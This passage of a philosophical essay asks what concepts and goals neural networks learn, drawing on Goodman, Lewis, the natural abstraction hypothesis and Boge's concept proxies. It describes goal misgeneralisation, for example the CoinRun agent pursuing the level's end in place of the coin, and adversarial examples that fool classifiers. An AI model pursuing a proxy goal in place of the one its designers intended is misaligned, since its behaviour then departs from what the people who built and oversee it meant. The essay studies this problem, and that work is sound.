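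The disjunction problem arises again when some training labels are wrong. Suppose a programmer wrongly labels three safe borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. The program might have learned "high risk", or it might have learned "high risk, or A, B or C". Which it learned could depend on what the programmer meant by the label or on what the labelled people actually have in common. It could also depend on the scoring rule. Suppose an applicant really is high risk, but the program lowers its estimate of that risk from 1% to 0.1%. The penalty rises by less than 2% under one common rule, the Brier score, but by 50% under another, log loss. Programs trained under the two rules will make different mistakes, and one set of mistakes might fit a stranger property better than "high risk".

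Cappelen and Dever would settle such choices by asking which theory of content lets users learn the most from the program. For the coin agent, the reward has the same role as the labels, so on a similar account, the agent's goal would probably be the coin.

They also consider the objection that content is unnecessary. We could treat the output of a stop-sign detector as evidence of a stop sign, much as we treat smoke as evidence of fire, without supposing that the output means anything. They reply that this assumes the detector is reliable. We know only that it responds to some complicated property S, which most of the stop signs in its training set had and most of the other images lacked. A few bits of coloured tape can make a stop sign lack S. They suspect that a full theory of when such evidence is reliable would closely resemble a theory of content.

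The reply also shows a limit of their own view. If labels make a program a stop-sign detector no matter what it responds to, then knowing its content doesn't help us predict whether tape will fool it. Similarly, the coin agent will run past the next coin whichever theory of its goal is right. Theories based on its rewards, designers or users tend to imply that its goal is the coin, while theories based on what moves it now imply that its goal is the right-hand end.

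### Are some extensions privileged?

Perhaps some competing concepts are better candidates than others. David Lewis argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that some properties are more *natural*, meaning that the things that share them really are alike. Green things resemble one another in a way that grue things do not. On this view, when a person's behaviour fits several interpretations, the right one best combines fit with naturalness, so people who say "plus" mean addition, not quus.

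This also gives an answer to Goodman's speakers of "grue". Lewis measured a property's naturalness roughly by how briefly it can be defined in terms of the most basic natural properties, so speakers can't freely choose the starting vocabulary. Marty and colleagues' ideal learner also prefers rules with short descriptions, but a description's length depends on the language the learner uses. A network's internal "language" may not resemble the one Lewis had in mind. For example, which colours the maze agents treated alike seems to have depended on how the game stored its images.

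John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a more testable idea, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. Let X be the complete state of some system and Y be things far away from it. Often a short summary f(X) contains everything in X that matters for Y:

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

A balloon holds an enormous number of gas molecules, but a few quantities such as temperature and pressure predict almost all of the gas's effects on distant objects. One hypothesis is that other systems can usually be summarized this briefly, that many everyday human concepts are such summaries, and that very different learners would discover the same ones. If so, a capable AI would have something close to our concept of a tree, because "tree" is a useful summary for any learner.

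If the hypothesis is true, it would rule out many grue-like concepts. It would not have stopped the coin agent from running to the right, because the coin and the end of the level are both natural concepts. The maze agent tracked both the cheese and the corner, which are both sensible candidates, and the hypothesis doesn't determine which one becomes the goal.

Yudkowsky doubts that we can count on the hypothesis at all. In *AGI Ruin* he argues that an advanced AI would not think in the concepts people use. As an extreme example, imagine a system that models the world entirely as quantum fields and learns to predict a philosopher's moral judgements. It could be right every time without any internal concept of a philosopher. If it then had to act where no philosopher was present, it could treat as approval some pattern in the fields that matched the philosopher's answers during training but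 no longer has anything to do with them.

Some of that worry is about ordinary generalisation, which designers can test on held-out data, but such tests do not cover situations in which nobody is there to supply the right answer. However, no real system has enough computing power to model a philosopher from quantum fields, so it has to summarise, and the hypothesis is about which summaries work.

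### Do different models agree?

One source of evidence is whether separately trained models organise things alike. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that they increasingly do, and called this the "Platonic representation hypothesis". For each model, they measured how similar the internal activity was for every pair of inputs, then compared these similarities across models. If two models both represent a horse as similar to a cow and very different from a car, their *alignment* is high, even if the numbers that make up their internal activity are completely different. Alignment rose as models became larger and more capable, including between text models and image models. The researchers attributed this to the models all approaching the structure of one underlying reality.

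Landau and Keren accept that similar structure is interesting but deny that it settles what the models represent. Models trained on similar data can learn the same proxy as easily as the same correct concept. If two networks both mistake dark cows for horses, for example, they will both place those cows near horses, and their alignment will be as high as if both were right.

The measurements of convergence are also in dispute. Landau and Keren report a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that chance correlations multiply as models grow. After Gröger's team corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence disappeared. The remaining similarity was local and related to particular tasks.

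*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) also reports mixed results from comparing networks with people. Engineers can reuse much of a network trained on one set of images for a different task, which would hardly work if it had learned only the quirks of the first set. But adding imperceptible noise to a picture of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon, so the classifier must rely partly on features that people do not use. Some of those features are useful. A sweater's texture, for example, predicts the label "sweater" very well, although people rarely need it.

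The disjunction problem arises even when researchers try to find a human concept in a network. In one method, they compare the network's activity on images of, say, basketballs with its activity on other images, and call the difference the "basketball" direction. If basketballs are the only orange things in the set, the direction may mean "orange". In another method, researchers compare the image regions where a single unit is active with regions that people have labelled. They counted a unit as representing a concept if the two regions overlapped by 4% of their combined area, and the best published examples reached only about 30%. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". Freiesleben therefore asks for evidence that removing a unit impairs the network's use of the concept, as well as evidence that the unit's activity and the concept occur together.

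### Stand-ins for concepts

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) questions whether networks have concepts, even in a modest sense that would apply to animals. Concepts in this sense are fairly stable, open to revision, and able to combine in new ways. For example, a dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat can combine its idea of that dog with either role.

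Boge thinks networks have *functional concept proxies* instead. A proxy for a concept, relative to a set of tasks, plays the same causal role as the concept in every task in the set, but not in some task outside it. Changing a task slightly can therefore expose the proxy, because its links to other concepts may be missing or wrong. In the training levels, something in the coin agent played the role that a concept of the coin's location would have played. If Boge is right, we needn't ask whether the agent misapplied a concept of the coin, because it had only a proxy.

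A referee asked Boge whether an automatic door would then have a proxy for "person". Boge says it presumably would, but that people built it in by hand, whereas networks develop their own. Telling a proxy from a poor concept is harder, since human concepts also fail in unfamiliar tasks. Boge distinguishes them partly on the grounds that networks train towards a single objective and form too few connections between ideas, but expected this argument to weaken as systems began to handle several kinds of input. Many now do, so the distinction may be one of degree.

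(In the broader sense of "concept" used so far, Boge's stand-ins count as concepts too.)

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: what the model's concept covers, whether that matches what the designers intended, and whether the designers' own concept definitely does or doesn't cover the new case.

The first question may have no complete answer. Shea thinks it is indeterminate whether a frog's state represents flies or flying nutritious objects, because a frog is too simple for the difference to matter to it.

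Designers can compare what a model does with what they wanted in a situation where the possible concepts would lead to different behavior, without first agreeing on a theory of content. A mismatch does not always mean that the model is worse. Boge also worries about networks that succeed by finding a real pattern for which people have no concept, so nobody can understand their success.

The third question applies Goodman's and Kripke's puzzles to the designers, whose past use of a word is finite, like a training set. They can usually say at once which new cases they meant to include, but sometimes they have to decide whether a case should count.

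| Case | What the model's concept covers | Does it match the designers' concept? | Did their concept already settle the new case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | The right-hand side, judged by its moves | No | Yes, they wanted the coin |
| KataGo and rings of stones | Groups that would be safe in ordinary shapes | No | Yes, the rules of Go settle it |
| Maze agent trained on a yellow line | Yellow things, in many training runs | Only if they wanted colour | No, the task never separated colour from shape |
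| Imagined police AI with an old definition of death | Anyone whose heart has stopped | It did, before heart transplants | No, doctors had to revise the definition |

The third question can also apply to truth probes, since people disagree about whether a statement about an invented city is false or neither true nor false.

In the first two cases, more varied training examples could at least show the model what its designers want. In the last two, someone first has to decide what the model should learn. For example, the designers of the maze can't assign a correct reward to a yellow gem until they choose between colour and shape.
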